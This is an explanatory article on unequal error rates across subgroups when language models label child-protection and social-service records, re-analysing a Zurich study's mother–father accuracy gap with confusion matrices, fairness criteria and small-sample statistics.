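# Unequal Accuracy Between Groups When Language Models Classify Social-Service Records

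## Case records, labels and error rates

Social workers write a great deal about the people they work with, mostly in prose such as visit notes, assessments and court reports. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can sort this prose into categories, for example by whether a report describes domestic violence or whether a parent cooperates with child protection workers. Researchers use the resulting labels to count things that agency databases leave out, and some agencies are exploring them as an aid to casework. A model that labels records accurately on average may still be more accurate for some groups of people than for others. In *Reasoning Language Models for complex assessments tasks*, Stoll, Perron and colleagues (2026) found that their best model correctly labelled 93% of mothers and 85% of fathers in child protection reports from Zurich. The difference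 between two such figures is called an accuracy gap, and the sets of records compared, here those about mothers and those about fathers, are called subgroups.

### What a record contains

A case record usually consists of several documents. *What makes an effective case record* (2019), a post by Ofsted, which inspects children's services in England, lists many kinds, including assessments, court reports, chronologies and records of visits to the child. Adult services keep similar files. Under Wakefield Council's *Recording and Keeping Records*, a record is any information that this English local authority holds about an adult with care needs or a carer, including emails and details of the person's home.

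Agencies keep these files partly because they are required to. In North Carolina, the law requires the county director to keep a record on every child for whom protective services begin, according to NCDHHS's *Case Record*, a policy of the state's health and human services department. Agencies also keep files for accountability. *Effective Documentation*, a chapter of a US federal guide for child protection caseworkers, asks them to record what their assessments found, what the agency decided at each stage and how much progress the family made towards its goals. Camden Council's *Ways of writing practice guidance* reminds social workers in London that children may later ask for their files to learn why the council intervened in their lives.

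A model may label a note about one phone call or a report covering two years of a family's life. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, obtained 52,748 case notes on 720 families from a Toronto child welfare agency, about 73 per family. Each note records one event, such as a phone call or a home visit, and notes averaged about 250 words in the sample that the team checked by hand. A separate service plan sets the family's goals, which caseworkers review with the family every six months. In Zurich, a social worker appointed by the authority to assist the child writes a report of about 1,300 words roughly every two years.

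### From text to label

Agency databases capture little of the information in written case records. Many record substance use as a single yes or no, if at all, and the Zurich researchers note that structured data omit parental cooperation. Most agencies cannot read every record by hand. Qi, Perron and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance*, estimate that experts would need 12,500 hours to classify 250,000 records at three minutes each, compared with about 292 hours for a small model on one workstation. Confidentiality rules generally keep such records out of public chatbots, so the model has to be small enough to run on the agency's or university's own machines.

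The labelling starts with a prompt, the written instruction that the model receives together with the record. Moon and colleagues used a very short one. It asked the model to summarise a case note and then to answer yes or no: does the summary indicate progress on a given activity from the family's service plan? Stoll and colleagues wrote a longer prompt with five parts:

1. an instruction to rely only on what the report explicitly documents;
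2. the question, with three possible answers (lack of cooperation, cooperation present or emerging, no evidence);
3. definitions, under which missed appointments or a refusal to follow professional guidance count as lack of cooperation;
4. guidelines for difficult cases, for example to judge the overall course of events when a report contains evidence both ways;
5. the text of the report.

Their model first generated step-by-step reasoning, then an answer with a justification. A second model received only that answer and extracted the category in a fixed format that software can tabulate. The researchers then merged two of the three categories, "cooperation present" and "no evidence", because their expert reviewers had trouble telling them apart. The merged label covers both a father who keeps every appointment and one the report barely mentions.

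Definitions matter just as much for subjects that seem more concrete. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) gave their model long lists of terms for seven classes of drugs and asked it to mark each class "Present" or "Absent" and quote the exact phrases that supported its answer. Under their rules, a drug counts as present even if the record mentions it only in connection with treatment or recovery. "Opioid: present" can therefore describe a parent who has been stable on methadone for years or one who overdosed last week, and someone who uses the label without reading the prompt will not know it covers both.

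### How to count the errors

To test a classifier, researchers compare its labels with expert labels, the answers of human reviewers who have read the same records. A record is positive if the experts find the condition in it (domestic violence, say, or a lack of cooperation) and negative if they do not. Every record then falls into one cell of a two-by-two table, the confusion matrix:

| | Experts: present | Experts: absent |
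|---|---|---|
| Model: present | correct flag (TP) | false flag (FP) |
| Model: absent | miss (FN) | correct negative (TN) |

The letters are the usual abbreviations for true positive, false positive, false negative and true negative. Four simple measures come straight from the table:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+FN+TN}\qquad \text{miss rate}=\frac{FN}{TP+FN}$$

$$\text{false flag rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

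Readers most often mix up the denominators. The miss rate is calculated only over records in which the condition is present, and the false flag rate only over those in which it is absent. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are correct. Many articles report sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false flag rate.

Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for lucky agreement. Suppose experts find the condition in a share $b$ of the records (the base rate) and the model flags a share $f$. Two raters who handed out labels at random in these proportions would agree on a share $p_e$ of the records, and kappa measures how far the observed accuracy $p_o$ rises above that level:

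$$p_e = bf+(1-b)(1-f)\qquad \kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Researchers conventionally call values above about 0.8 "almost perfect". If exactly half the records are positive, $p_e$ is one half whatever the model predicts, and kappa equals twice the accuracy minus one.

### Overall accuracy

Qi and colleagues built four tests from child welfare investigation summaries in Michigan, one each for substance-related problems, domestic violence, firearms and opioids. Each test has 500 records, half of them positive. They recommend a version of Qwen3, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 4 billion parameters (numerical values learned in training), while the largest model in the Zurich study has over 200 billion. They ran the Qwen3 model in a mode that generates reasoning steps before the answer. The last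 column of the table below is a check, because kappa must equal one minus the miss rate minus the false flag rate when half the records are positive.

| Condition | Published kappa | Miss rate | False flag rate | Kappa implied by the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance-related problems | 0.93 | 1% | 2% | 0.97 |
| Domestic violence | 0.74 | 7% | 7% | 0.86 |
| Firearms | 0.89 | 5% | 0% | 0.95 |
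| Opioids | 0.96 | 1% | 1% | 0.98 |

The published figures are inconsistent, by more than rounding can explain. For domestic violence, the kappa corresponds to 65 wrong labels in 500, but the error rates correspond to 35. The article's abstract also gives a range of 0.93 to 0.96 for the three easier tasks, while its detailed results put firearms at 0.89. These discrepancies make the exact error rates uncertain, but they do not overturn the general finding that small models do well on these tasks.

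The source of the reference labels also differs between tasks. Trained social work students labelled the records on substance problems and domestic violence, with kappas among themselves of 0.80 and 0.84. The labels for opioids and firearms came from dictionaries of search terms, so a high kappa on those tasks partly reflects agreement with a keyword search. Domestic violence requires more interpretation. The largest Qwen3 model in the comparison, with 32 billion parameters, reached a kappa of 0.85 on it without the reasoning mode. *Benchmarking Local Large Language Models for Child Welfare Text Analysis*, a related conference abstract (Qi, Perron and colleagues, 2026), identifies housing instability as another difficult topic, because the signs range from outright homelessness to a mention of frequent moves.

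A test set that is half positive also gives higher precision than one where positives are rarer. For domestic violence, the published false positive and false negative rates are both 7%. At those rates, 93% of the model's flags are correct when half the records are positive. If only one record in twenty were positive, 41% would be correct, because false flags from the many negative records would outnumber the correct ones.

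Perron and colleagues found that a language model was less precise when it flagged rare drugs. A reviewer checked 900 records from one Midwestern state: about 100 that the model had flagged for each of seven drug classes, 100 that it had labelled free of substance problems, and 100 in which it had found a problem without identifying a drug. Precision was 100% for alcohol and opioids, 99% for cannabis and stimulants, and 92% for sedatives, but only 56% for hallucinogens and 35% for inhalants. In one record, the model took "acid" to mean LSD when it referred to a chemical for breaking down crack cocaine.

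This classifier's miss rate for any particular drug is unknown. The reviewer judged whether the model's flags were right, and the comparison records were ones in which the model had named no drug. If the model correctly flagged cannabis in a record but overlooked heroin, the miss would not have counted as an error. The kappa of 1.00 for opioids therefore does not rule out missed opioids. The labels also vary slightly between runs. When the team classified about 15,000 records twice with identical settings, agreement on specific drugs ranged from 92.1% for stimulants to 97.1% for alcohol and cannabis.

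The benchmark study, the substance study and the conference abstract do not report results by sex, race or any other subgroup of people. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They point out that caseworkers describe similar behaviour differently across demographic groups, that a model can score well by learning those habits, and that only comparing error rates between groups would reveal the harm. An overall accuracy of 93% could mean 93% in each of two equally large groups, or 98% in one and 88% in the other.

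### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Comparing accuracy by group can still miss a large difference. Suppose a model labels 90 records correctly in each of two groups of 100, and each group has 50 positives.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 42 | 48 |
| Misses | 8 | 2 |
| False flags | 2 | 8 |
| Correct negatives | 48 | 42 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Miss rate | 8/50 = 16% | 2/50 = 4% |
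| False flag rate | 2/50 = 4% | 8/50 = 16% |
| Precision | 42/44 = 95% | 48/56 = 86% |

Accuracy and kappa are the same for both groups, but the model misses the condition four times as often in group A and wrongly flags people four times as often in group B. If the condition is a lack of cooperation, the model labels 44 parents in group A and 56 in group B as uncooperative, although the true number is 50 in each group.

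The Toronto data contain a real case of this, with families grouped by how long the agency worked with them. Moon and colleagues labelled 6,031 notes by hand and compared their labels with the model's answers, where "positive" means that a note shows progress on a planned activity. The model agreed with the human labels on 72.7% of notes for cases that lasted 233 to 387 days and on 73.0% for cases of 388 days or more. The miss rates were also close, at 14.6% and 13.4%, but the false flag rate was 47.0% in the first group and 38.2% in the second. Accuracy was still nearly equal because the second group had a larger share of negative notes, which the model got wrong more often than positive ones. The published figures imply that about 61% of notes in the first group showed progress and about 45% in the second. Precision was higher in the first group, at roughly 74% compared with 65%, even though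 its false flag rate was also higher.

The researchers traced many of the errors to the text. If the plan mentioned a "safety plan", the model tended to count any passage about safety as progress. It missed notes in which a hospital's acronym was the only sign that a parent was getting treatment. Because the team had removed names for privacy, the model often credited an activity meant for one person to whoever appeared in the note. A human reader could usually tell from the pronouns which parent the plan meant.

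### What errors cost and what counts as fair

When a label marks a danger or a need, a missed case can leave a child at risk or a family without help, and a false positive records an unfounded concern about a parent. Lukmanjaya (2025), in *Leveraging AI to Investigate Child Maltreatment Text Narratives*, warns that such errors could contribute to unnecessary family separations. Cooperation is a sensitive label because, as Moon and colleagues point out, some existing risk tools use it to predict maltreatment. Errors in research do less direct harm, since a wrong label distorts a statistic and may never reach a caseworker.

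Who is harmed by each type of error depends on what the label marks. In *The Accuracy Trap*, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) turned labels like Toronto's into a risk score for each of 583 families. The score is one minus the share of the family's notes that show progress. A miss counts against the parents because it hides progress they have made and raises their score, while a false flag makes a stalled case look better than it is. Whether a high score harms the family depends on whether the agency responds with support or closer scrutiny. The notes can also be used as evidence in court.

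Researchers have proposed several criteria for treating groups fairly, and each one holds a different measure equal:

- Equal accuracy requires the same share of correct labels in every group.
- Equal miss rates, which computer scientists call equal opportunity, require that a condition that is present be overlooked equally often in every group.
- Equal miss and false flag rates, or equalized odds, add the same requirement for people in whose records the condition is absent.
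- Equal precision, or predictive parity, requires that a flag be equally likely to be correct whichever group the person belongs to.

Groups A and B above satisfy the first criterion and fail the other three. The Zurich figures of 93% and 85% concern only the first, so they do not show whether the model more often misses a father's lack of cooperation or more often flags one that the report does not support. Equal miss rates seem like the minimum requirement for a tool that screens for danger to children, but false flags and precision matter at least as much when the tool's flags end up in a parent's file. An imperfect classifier cannot equalize precision and both error rates at once when base rates differ between groups, so an agency cannot require all three.

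## Mothers and fathers in Zurich child protection reports

Stoll and colleagues posted their Zurich study as a preprint on 15 February 2026. They mainly wanted to find out whether a language model could judge parental cooperation at all. Cooperation is harder to label than drug use or firearms. A parent may resist for a year and then start working with the social worker, or may attend every appointment but ignore the advice, and a single report can contain evidence of both cooperation and resistance. The team also wanted to compare mothers with fathers, and expected a difference because earlier research had found that child protection workers write about mothers in more detail.

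### Reports and prompts

The researchers obtained all 29,770 reports that the canton's court-like Child Protection Authorities received from appointed social workers between 2008 and 2022. The reports cover 12,607 cases and come from 14 agencies in a region with about 220,000 children. Half the cases lasted longer than 3.3 years and the longest fifth averaged about ten, so many families have several reports. Since 2008 the reports have followed a standard outline that covers the legal mandate, the child's situation, the views of the child and parents, a prognosis and recommendations. The outline, as Stoll and colleagues describe it, has no heading for cooperation, so evidence of cooperation can appear anywhere in the five or so pages.

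The model processed each report with two parallel prompts, one about the mother and one about the father. Both prompts offered the same three answers, which the researchers later merged into two. A case counts as uncooperative for a parent if at least one of its reports is classified as uncooperative for that parent.

Two rules in the prompts affect what the labels mean. First, a parent counts as lacking cooperation if the authority has formally instructed them under Article 307 of the Swiss Civil Code, which creates a legal duty to comply. Second, when a report refers to "the parents", the model must apply the statement to both. A sentence such as "the parents kept all appointments" therefore counts as evidence about the father even if the social worker mostly met the mother. The paper does not report whether the human reviewers followed the same rule. If they did not, some of the model's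 apparent errors reflect different instructions, and these would probably be more common for the parent whom the report mentions less.

### Four systems

The team compared three reasoning models from the Qwen3 family, chosen partly because they handle German well. The paper lists the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, at 255 billion parameters, although the name indicates 235 billion, of which 22 billion are active at a time. The other two have 32 billion and 4 billion parameters.

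The fourth system uses the group's earlier method, retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches the report for passages that seem relevant to the question, and the model labels the parent from those passages alone. The team had used retrieval in a 2025 article on psychological maltreatment, *Case reports unlocked*, which they also cite for a first attempt at classifying cooperation that reached 80% accuracy. The researchers examined the errors in that attempt and found that the method could not reconcile contradictory evidence or track how cooperation changed over the reporting period. Maltreatment seems to have been easier to classify. Perron and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Stoll's group in which a model sorting types of maltreatment exceeded the level of agreement between human reviewers.

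In the 2026 comparison, the retrieval method used a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model. The largest Qwen3 model was nine percentage points more accurate overall, but this gap cannot be attributed to step-by-step reasoning alone, because the two setups also differed in model family, prompt, and how much of the report the model received.

Greater accuracy also required more time and memory. The largest model needed about 45 seconds per report and at least 192 gigabytes of graphics memory, and it took roughly 375 hours to process the whole collection. The smaller Qwen3 models took four to eight seconds per report. The paper's estimate for people doing the same work is 5,000 hours, at ten minutes per report.

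### The hundred reports with expert labels

To score the four systems, two reviewers with graduate training in social work and experience in child protection each read the same 100 reports. They noted the passages relevant to cooperation and put each parent in one of the three categories. They then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. This produced 200 expert labels, one for each of the two parents in each report.

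The researchers did not pick the 100 reports purely at random. They wanted enough examples of each combination of labels, so they sampled from four groups:

- both parents uncooperative: 20 reports
- neither parent uncooperative: 20 reports
- only the mother uncooperative: 15 reports
- only the father uncooperative: 15 reports

These groups add up to 70 reports. The paper does not account for the other 30 or specify which model's labels were used to form the groups.

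### Accuracy by model

| System | Mothers | Fathers | Gap (mothers minus fathers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Qwen3 model | 93% | 85% | +8 points |
| Medium Qwen3 model (32 billion) | 86% | 82% | +4 points |
| Smallest Qwen3 model (4 billion) | 79% | 81% | −2 points |
| Retrieval method | 85% | 75% | +10 points |

Stoll and colleagues write that the eight-point gap "persisted across model sizes", but the figures they give in the same sentence contradict this. The gap was half as large in the medium model, and the smallest model was slightly more accurate for fathers.

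Each parent has 100 labels, so the percentages convert directly into errors. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the medium and then the largest, errors about mothers fall from 21 to 14 to 7, and errors about fathers fall from 19 to 18 to 15. Most of the improvement is therefore in labels about mothers. On these figures, an agency that upgraded from the smallest model to the largest would get more accurate labels for both parents, but also a higher error rate for fathers than for mothers, which the smallest model did not have.

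### Which errors the largest model made

For the largest model, the preprint includes confusion matrices for each parent, with rows and columns labeled "True" and "False", but does not define these labels. "True" could mean either that the parent has no documented lack of cooperation or that the parent does lack cooperation. Its meaning determines which errors are misses and which are false flags.

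| Expert label | Model's label | Mothers | Fathers | If "True" means no documented lack of cooperation | If "True" means lack of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 34 | 26 | correct flag | correct negative |
| False | True | 3 | 5 | miss | false flag |
| True | False | 4 | 10 | false flag | miss |
| True | True | 59 | 59 | correct negative | correct flag |

The counts look sound. They add up to 100 for each parent, give accuracies of 93% for mothers and 85% for fathers, and reproduce the published kappas of 0.85 and 0.66. These checks can't show what "True" means, because swapping the two class labels changes neither accuracy nor kappa.

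The paper describes the same errors in two contradictory ways. It first reports that the model missed 5 actual cases of non-cooperation among fathers (16%) and 3 among mothers (8%), which makes "False" the uncooperative class, with 31 fathers and 37 mothers. The next sentence gives false positive rates of 16.1% for fathers and 8.1% for mothers, which are the same 5 of 31 and 3 of 37. These parents cannot be both uncooperative people whom the model missed and cooperative people whom it wrongly flagged.

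The combined figures contain a similar contradiction. The paper describes 132 of the 200 labels as "actual cases of cooperation" and the other 68 as cases without a documented lack of cooperation. Taken literally, this means the sample included no uncooperative parents.

### Why "True" probably means no documented lack of cooperation

Most of the wording is easiest to reconcile if "True" means no documented lack of cooperation. The paper's discussion section repeats that the model missed 16% of documented non-cooperation by fathers, and adds that both the models and the reviewers were more likely to miss it in fathers. This reading would also explain the puzzling "false positives". Statistical software often treats "True" as the positive class, so a "false positive" would be a parent whom the model wrongly labelled as cooperative, meaning that it missed non-cooperation.

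The methods section, however, defines a positive prediction as "lack of cooperation". The paper also describes the overall false positive rate of 11.8% (8 of 68) as the rate at which the model flagged problems "where none existed". It compares this with 25.0% for the retrieval method and concludes that reasoning reduced such errors.

That comparison can be checked, because the published scores for the retrieval method contain enough information to rebuild its errors. In every row, the preprint gives the same value for recall (another word for sensitivity) as for accuracy. This happens when software calculates a score for each class and averages the scores in proportion to class size. The published precision is the same kind of average. For fathers, the retrieval method made 25 errors. Let $x$ be the errors among the 31 "False" fathers and $y$ the errors among the 69 "True" fathers. Then:

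$$x+y=25,\qquad 0.31\cdot\frac{31-x}{31-x+y}+0.69\cdot\frac{69-y}{69-y+x}\approx 0.82$$

Setting $x=3$ and $y=22$ gives a precision of 0.822. No other split matches both this precision and the published F1 score of 0.76, which combines precision and recall. For mothers, the same calculation allows either 1 error among the 37 "False" mothers and 14 among the 63 "True" ones, or 2 and 13 respectively.

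For mothers and fathers combined, the retrieval method was wrong on 4 or 5 of the 68 cases labeled "False" (6% or 7%) and 35 or 36 of the 132 labeled "True" (27%). If "True" means lack of cooperation, its false flag rate was 6% or 7%, well below the largest model's 11.8%, and the paper's claim of an improvement is backwards. If "True" means no documented lack of cooperation, its false flag rate was about 27%, close to the published 25.0%, and the claim holds. The largest model's false flag rate would then be 14 of 132, or 10.6%, since 11.8% would be its miss rate.

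The rebuilt counts may also explain the 30 unaccounted-for reports. They imply that the retrieval method put 50 of the 100 fathers and 48 or 50 of the mothers in the "False" class, as would happen if the sample had been balanced on that method's labels. If the two groups in which only one parent lacked cooperation had 30 reports each instead of 15, the total would be 100, with 50 flagged mothers and 50 flagged fathers. This is a guess, and 25 reports in every group would fit equally well. If the sample was balanced on the retrieval method's labels, the comparison is somewhat unfair to that method, because adding extra reports that it flagged also adds extra false flags.

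### Misses and false flags for each parent

The largest model did worse for fathers on both kinds of error, whichever meaning of "True" is correct:

| Measure | Mothers, if "True" means no documented lack | Fathers, if "True" means no documented lack | Mothers, if "True" means lack | Fathers, if "True" means lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 3/37 = 8% | 5/31 = 16% | 4/63 = 6% | 10/69 = 14% |
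| False flag rate | 4/63 = 6% | 10/69 = 14% | 3/37 = 8% | 5/31 = 16% |
| Precision | 34/38 = 89% | 26/36 = 72% | 59/62 = 95% | 59/64 = 92% |
| Parents flagged | 38 | 36 | 62 | 64 |
| Parents truly uncooperative | 37 | 31 | 63 | 69 |

In the Zurich reports, the model's miss rate and false-flag rate are both roughly twice as high for fathers as for mothers. On these counts alone, the model fails the criteria of equal accuracy, equal miss rates and equalized odds. This comparison does not test whether gaps of this size could arise by chance in 100 reports.

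The meaning of "True" does affect precision and whether the model flagged too many or too few parents overall. Under the more likely meaning, the experts found no documented lack of cooperation for 10 of the 36 fathers the model flagged as uncooperative, compared with 4 of the 38 mothers it flagged. The model also flagged five too many fathers and one too many mothers in total. Under the other meaning, it flagged five too few fathers and one too few mothers, and its precision was nearly the same for both groups. Someone using the labels to compare how often mothers and fathers cooperate would need to know which meaning is correct before adjusting for the errors.

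The published precision of 0.86 for fathers is an average over both classes, so it also reflects how often the model was right to leave a father unflagged. A reader who relied on the definition in the methods section would instead conclude that 86% of the flags on fathers were right. On the likelier meaning of "True", 72% of them were.

The retrieval method made different errors, mostly false flags. If "True" means no documented lack of cooperation, it wrongly flagged 22 of 69 fathers (32%) and 13 or 14 of 63 mothers (21% or 22%), but missed only 3 uncooperative fathers and 1 or 2 uncooperative mothers. Its ten-point accuracy gap came almost entirely from false flags on fathers. The largest Qwen3 model reduced those from 22 to 10 but had two more misses. That is a clear improvement for a researcher counting uncooperative fathers, but an agency using the labels to decide which files to reread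 might still prefer the retrieval method because it missed fewer.

The team could clarify the meaning of "True" in one sentence. Their code, which they say is public, should also show which category the software stored under that name. Lead author Dragan Stoll's staff page at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences lists a successor to the preprint, a 2026 article in *Research on Social Work Practice* with the new title *Parental cooperation from Swiss child protection reports*. The counts above come from the February preprint.

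ZHAW's *AI for Child Protection* describes a related project, which began in July 2025 and which Stoll leads with the canton's youth office. The project aims to predict which interventions will succeed, using administrative data and case notes, and to test three decision-support prototypes with professionals. The plan includes a phase for measuring and reducing bias. It does not mention cooperation labels, but measuring bias in such a tool would pose the same problem if nobody recorded which outcome counted as positive.

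### Three categories instead of two

All the figures so far merge two of the original three categories, "cooperation present" and "no evidence". With the three categories kept separate, the largest model's accuracy fell from 89% to 78% and its kappa from 0.76 to 0.65. It made 44 errors with three categories and 22 with two, so half of the 44 were confusions between the two merged categories.

Merging "no evidence" with "cooperation present" is reasonable if the only question is whether a report documents a problem. According to the preprint, social workers tend to write down resistance and mention cooperation only in passing, so the absence of complaints often means that things are going tolerably well. But the merger could hide a difference between parents. A father whom the report barely mentions belongs in "no evidence". If the model labels him "cooperation present", the two-category score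 counts that as correct. The preprint has no three-category results for mothers and fathers separately, so readers cannot tell whether such errors were more common for fathers.

The ranking of the models did not change with three categories. The paper takes this as a sign that merging categories did not favour any particular model. It is weaker evidence that merging did not favour one parent, since a model can keep its rank while its errors shift from mothers to fathers.

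### Do the records explain the gap?

Stoll and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the records. The two reviewers also agreed less often about fathers than about mothers before they reached a consensus, from which Stoll and colleagues infer that the reports contain less usable information about fathers' cooperation. They go further in the abstract, where they present the lower accuracy for fathers as support for the argument that child protection workers focus more on mothers.

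The smallest model labelled the same reports and did no worse for fathers, which is compatible with this explanation if thin records limit accuracy. A weak model makes so many mistakes of its own that the limit hardly matters, while a strong model gets close to it, and does so sooner for fathers because the reports contain less about them. That would produce roughly the pattern in the Qwen3 results, where errors about mothers fell by two thirds and errors about fathers by only a fifth. The retrieval method fits less well, since it had the largest gap of all but was no more accurate overall than the smallest model. Its search step may have found fewer useful passages about fathers, but this was not tested.

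The model itself could also have contributed to the results. Language models learn assumptions about mothers and fathers from their training text, and a larger model could apply them more consistently. The authors tried to limit such biases by defining cooperation explicitly in the prompts, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule them out. Their study compares different people described in different words, so it cannot separate the effect of the word "father" from the effect of what social workers write about fathers. Separating the two would have required giving the model the same report twice, once with the parents' roles exchanged.

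## What a hundred records can show and how many are needed

Stoll and colleagues give no confidence interval or significance test for the gap between 93% and 85%, but they publish enough counts to calculate most of what is missing. The calculations below that distinguish misses from false flags assume that the preprint's "True" class means no documented lack of cooperation, which is the more likely reading.

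### How far off the figures could be

A different 100 reports from the same archive would have given slightly different percentages. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For a difference between two independent groups of 100, the usual formula is:

$$0.93-0.85\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.93\cdot0.07}{100}+\frac{0.85\cdot0.15}{100}}=0.08\pm0.086$$

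The interval runs from −0.6 to 16.6 percentage points, so the counts are compatible with either no gap or a gap twice as large as the one observed.

This formula assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of test sets for which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 items per set, intervals of this type that were supposed to capture the truth 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They also break down when errors are few. For the 3 missed mothers out of 37, the formula gives a miss rate between −0.7% and 16.9%, and a model with no errors at all would get an interval of zero width. The bootstrap, which resamples the data thousands of times, was also overconfident. For a single proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ records, Bowyer and colleagues recommend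 either a simple Bayesian interval or Wilson's, with $z=1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Applied to the largest Zurich model, Wilson's formula gives these ranges:

| Measure | Mothers | 95% interval | Fathers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93/100 | 86–97% | 85/100 | 77–91% |
| Miss rate | 3/37 | 3–21% | 5/31 | 7–33% |
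| False flag rate | 4/63 | 2–15% | 10/69 | 8–25% |
| Precision | 34/38 | 76–96% | 26/36 | 56–84% |

The miss rates are the least certain, because they depend on so few parents. Fathers' miss rate was twice that of mothers, but the model missed only five fathers and three mothers. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would divide eight misses at least this unevenly between 37 mothers and 31 fathers. This probability, the p-value, is about 0.45. It is about 0.16 for the false flag rates and about 0.08 for precision. None of these is below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

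A Bayesian calculation expresses the same evidence as a probability, which many readers find easier to use. It treats every miss rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible for each group of parents, then updates on the counts. The result is an 84% probability that the model's true miss rate is higher for fathers. The same method gives about a 96% probability that the model is less accurate for fathers. A real gap is therefore likely, but an 84% probability is a weak basis for redesigning a system.

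### Two labels from the same report

These calculations all treat mothers and fathers as separate samples, but in Zurich each report supplied one label for the mother and one for the father. A confusing report may lead the model to mislabel both parents, which adds nothing to the accuracy gap. A paired test is therefore the appropriate one for the gap.

McNemar's test uses only the reports in which the model was right about one parent and wrong about the other. If the model were equally accurate for both, the error in each of these reports would be equally likely to be about the mother or the father, like a fair coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates how often fair tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

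The model made 7 errors on mothers and 15 on fathers. The preprint does not give the number of reports in which it was wrong about both, and the result depends on that number:

| Reports with both labels wrong | Only mother wrong | Only father wrong | Exact p | Mid-p | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 15 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −1.4 to 17.1 |
| 1 | 6 | 14 | 0.12 | 0.08 | −1.0 to 16.7 |
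| 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.08 | 0.049 | −0.2 to 15.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.8 to 14.9 |
| 7 | 0 | 8 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 2.0 to 13.7 |

The gap is eight points in every row. With no overlap, it is the net result of 22 reports, some counting against fathers and some in their favor. It comes from only eight reports when the overlap is complete, and all eight count against fathers.

The mid-p column uses a less cautious version of the test, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends this version for paired yes-or-no data, after comparing methods for small evaluations in simulations. The intervals in the last column use the Bonett–Price method, which Arawjo also recommends. It adds one imaginary report to each of the two discordant counts. In Arawjo's simulations, Bonett–Price did better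 in the worst cases than the Bayesian method Bowyer and colleagues had favoured for paired comparisons, and it ran much faster.

If errors about the two parents were unrelated, about one report in 100 would contain both (7% of 15%), and the gap would not be significant by either test. The overlap could well be larger, because some reports are harder to interpret than others and the prompts told the model to apply any statement about "the parents" to both. Nobody outside the project can say whether the eight-point gap is statistically significant until the team publishes the number of reports with errors about both parents.

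Pairing helps less with miss rates, because a report allows a paired comparison of misses only if both parents were truly uncooperative. The preprint doesn't give the number of such reports in the sample.

### A sample chosen by model labels

Stoll and colleagues selected reports partly by how a model had already classified them, which makes sense when a condition is uncommon. The largest model flagged about 18% of mothers and fathers across all 29,770 reports, so a random sample of 100 would have contained only about 18 flagged mothers and 18 flagged fathers. Their sample contained 38 flagged mothers and 36 flagged fathers.

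Because the selection was uneven, the percentages in the sample no longer describe the archive. The published totals for reports flagged for the mother, the father and either parent imply that, across the whole archive, the model flagged both parents in 1,377 reports, only the mother in 3,884, only the father in 4,106 and neither in 20,403. The sampling plan took 20 reports from the group with both parents flagged and 20 from the group with neither. If this model's labels had defined the groups, each sampled report with neither parent flagged would represent about 1,020 reports in the archive, and each with both flagged would represent about 69.

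Survey researchers correct for this by weighting every record by the number it represents. The preprint does not break down errors by these four combinations, but a cruder correction is possible using each parent's own label. Suppose the model flagged $N_f$ parents in the archive and left $N_u$ unflagged. Let $p$ be the share of flags that the experts confirmed and $m$ the share of unflagged parents who were misses. Then:

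$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{N_u\,m}{N_u\,m+N_f\,p}$$

| | Mothers | Fathers |
|---|---|---|
| Parents flagged in the archive | 5,261 | 5,483 |
| Flags confirmed in the sample | 34 of 38 | 26 of 36 |
| Implied correct flags | 4,707 | 3,960 |
| Implied false flags | 554 | 1,523 |
| Misses among unflagged parents in the sample | 3 of 62 | 5 of 64 |
| Implied misses | 1,186 | 1,897 |
| Weighted miss rate | 20% | 32% |
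| Weighted false flag rate | 2% | 6% |
| Weighted accuracy | 94% | 89% |

The miss rates are now at least double those in the sample (8% and 16%), while the false flag rates have fallen from 6% and 14%. Misses occur only among unflagged parents, who were underrepresented in the sample. Each unflagged mother in the sample represents about 395 in the archive, compared with 138 for each flagged mother. The accuracy gap shrinks from 8 points to 5.6, with an interval of about −2 to 13 if the two parents are treated as independent.

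These estimates rest on three assumptions. The first is that the more likely reading of "True" is correct. Under the other reading, the weighted miss rates would be 34% for mothers and 57% for fathers, so the ambiguity matters far more for the archive than it did for the sample.

The second is that the sampled reports are typical of all reports in which the model gave that parent the same label. This would be wrong if another system's labels had guided the selection, as the rebuilt counts for the retrieval method suggest. The unflagged reports in the sample would then include too many that the retrieval method had flagged. Those reports are probably harder to classify than average, so the weighted miss rates would be too high.

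The third is that the experts' consensus labels are correct.

Even if all three hold, the estimates are very imprecise. One more missed mother in the sample would raise the weighted rate from 20% to 25%, and one fewer would lower it to 14%. The plausible ranges are about 8% to 41% for mothers and 17% to 51% for fathers, and these account only for uncertainty about the share of misses among unflagged parents. The weighted figures show that the miss rates of 8% and 16% should not be applied to the archive, but they are too rough to replace those rates.

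### How many records a comparison needs

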